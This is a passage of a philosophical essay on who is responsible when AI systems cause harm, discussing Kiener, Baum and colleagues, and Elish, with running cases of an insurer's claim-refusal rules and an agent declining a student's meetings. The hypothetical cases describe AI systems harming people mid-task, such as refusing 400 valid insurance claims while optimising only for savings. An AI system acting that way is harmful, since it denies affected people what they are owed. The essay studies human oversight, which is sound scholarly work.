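Sometimes nobody is at fault, or nobody can tell who is. Enoch (2012) argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* that people can then make themselves responsible by an act of will, and that they sometimes have a duty to. They can do this only for things within what he calls the penumbra of their agency, which he says may include the actions of their country or their young children. Nobody alive today can take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, because it is too remote from anything they do.

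Kiener applies a similar idea to AI systems. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI creates "responsibility gaps", in which a system causes harm and nobody is morally responsible. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a military commander should accept, in advance, blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. A commander who is at fault is already blameworthy whether or not she accepted blame in advance, and accepting it can't make a faultless commander blameworthy, just as people don't become worthy of hate by declaring that they are. Likewise, the insurer can't make its officer blameworthy by having her sign a statement accepting all blame for the system's rules.

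Kiener thinks people can instead take on answerability, an obligation to explain the harm to those entitled to an explanation. It may bring further duties to apologize, check on the people affected and prevent a repetition. He compares taking on answerability to promising. David Owens argues that promises exist because people benefit from having authority over what others owe them, since the recipient of a promise can insist that it be kept or release the person who made it. Keller similarly has an interest in being owed an explanation and in deciding whether to demand it.

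One objection is that her need for an explanation might create the obligation by itself, so that no one would have to take responsibility for the obligation to exist. Kiener answers that wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't impose one. His neighbour may want him to be obliged to paint the neighbour's house, but that doesn't make him obliged to paint it. He allows that a person's needs sometimes oblige others to help, but doubts that they could oblige people to apologize for things those people weren't responsible for.

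This ground has a limited role in the running case. The officer who read the summary chose the rule knowing about the refusals, so they aren't in the penumbra of her agency, and saying "I take responsibility" only acknowledges that she was already responsible. It could make a difference if a configuration error had switched the rule on and the rule had refused 400 claims before anyone could have known. Kiener limits the power to take responsibility to people involved in developing or using the system, which would include the officer and the engineers but not an executive at a rival insurer. His argument is about individuals, but it seems reasonable to let the insurer take responsibility through a spokesperson, since it uses the system and can explain, apologize and pay.

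If taking responsibility is optional, everyone may decline. Kiener therefore suggests making it a condition of certain jobs. He thinks requiring people to answer for a harm is fairer than requiring them to accept blame, because they can still give their side.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who sets the rules for an AI agent is answerable for harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong and never volunteered. The paper calls this "strict moral answerability", after legal offences that require no guilty state of mind.

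In the paper's main example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence, including declining meetings. She can't review dozens of messages an hour, so she gives the agent rules in advance, inspects the results and revises the rules. Suppose the declined meetings gradually cut a student off from supervision. The student can demand an answer even if the researcher didn't foresee this. She might justify the pattern by showing that her other commitments were more urgent. Or she might admit that the rules were inadequate but offer an excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't her fault. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

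David Shoemaker denies that people are answerable in cases like this when they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that the researcher had an earlier opportunity, when she took precautions against this type of harm. Shoemaker could answer that if her precautions were good, they reflect her judgment at its best, so there is nothing to criticize. But saying that she owes an explanation isn't yet criticizing her. The student loses something important if nobody owes her an explanation, and the researcher is well placed to give one.

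In the closest version of the insurer's case, the officer gives standing authority in January and the system adopts the rule in March. She owes Keller an answer even though she has never seen the rule. She would struggle to find an excuse, because she set no limit on refusals and could easily have predicted that a system told only to save money might refuse too much. When she approves each rule separately, the same reasoning applies to her precautions, such as what she requires the summaries to include.

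Baum and colleagues don't extend their account to organizations in the researcher's position. But they reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided among people. The researcher and the company that provides the system can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If the insurer is an agent in its own right, there is a good case for holding it fully answerable too, because it decides how much time the officer has and what the system is set to maximize. Keller could then demand a full answer from both the insurer and the officer, who couldn't discharge her obligation by referring Keller to head office.

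Strict answerability leaves less responsibility for anyone to take on voluntarily. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. A person might still take responsibility for harm outside her role, or make an explicit commitment to someone who would otherwise not know whom to ask.

### The approver who takes the blame

All of these grounds place at least some responsibility on the officer, which worries the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.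 The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced up, and the pilots lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying the plane by hand in such conditions.

An insurer could easily use its officer this way. It could tell the press that a senior manager approved every rule, without mentioning that she had only seconds to review each one. Experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the public would accept this account, since participants held a person more responsible when her partner was an AI system. Baum and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their own proposal, because documented rules and regular inspections can look like control even when nobody is exercising it.

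Answering for a harm is, in principle, different from taking the blame for it. The officer can explain that the insurer gave her no time and a misleading summary, and if that is true she has an excuse. But facing Keller and a room of journalists is a burden even with a perfect excuse, and the audience may not distinguish between answering for the harm and being to blame for it.

Another reply is that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. Blaming the officer doesn't reduce the insurer's responsibility, so it gives the insurer no moral protection. It may still give practical protection, because a regulator has limited time and journalists may lose interest once someone has resigned. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, and here the insurer should usually pay, because it holds the money and set up the approvals.

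The most useful reply is to change the officer's job. If she has to answer for the rules, the insurer should give her time to read them, an explanation of where each saving comes from, and the power to refuse without being overruled. Baum and colleagues argue for delaying the use of a system if nobody can make it properly overseeable. An insurer that finds this too expensive should stop presenting her signature as a safeguard.

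Elish is concerned with people who get more blame than their control over events warrants, so her argument doesn't protect every approver. An officer who signs 40 proposals unread because her managers will discipline her for delays is in a moral crumple zone if she alone takes the blame. The term doesn't apply to an officer who had all afternoon to review a rule, read that 400 people with valid claims would lose their money, and could have stopped it with one email.
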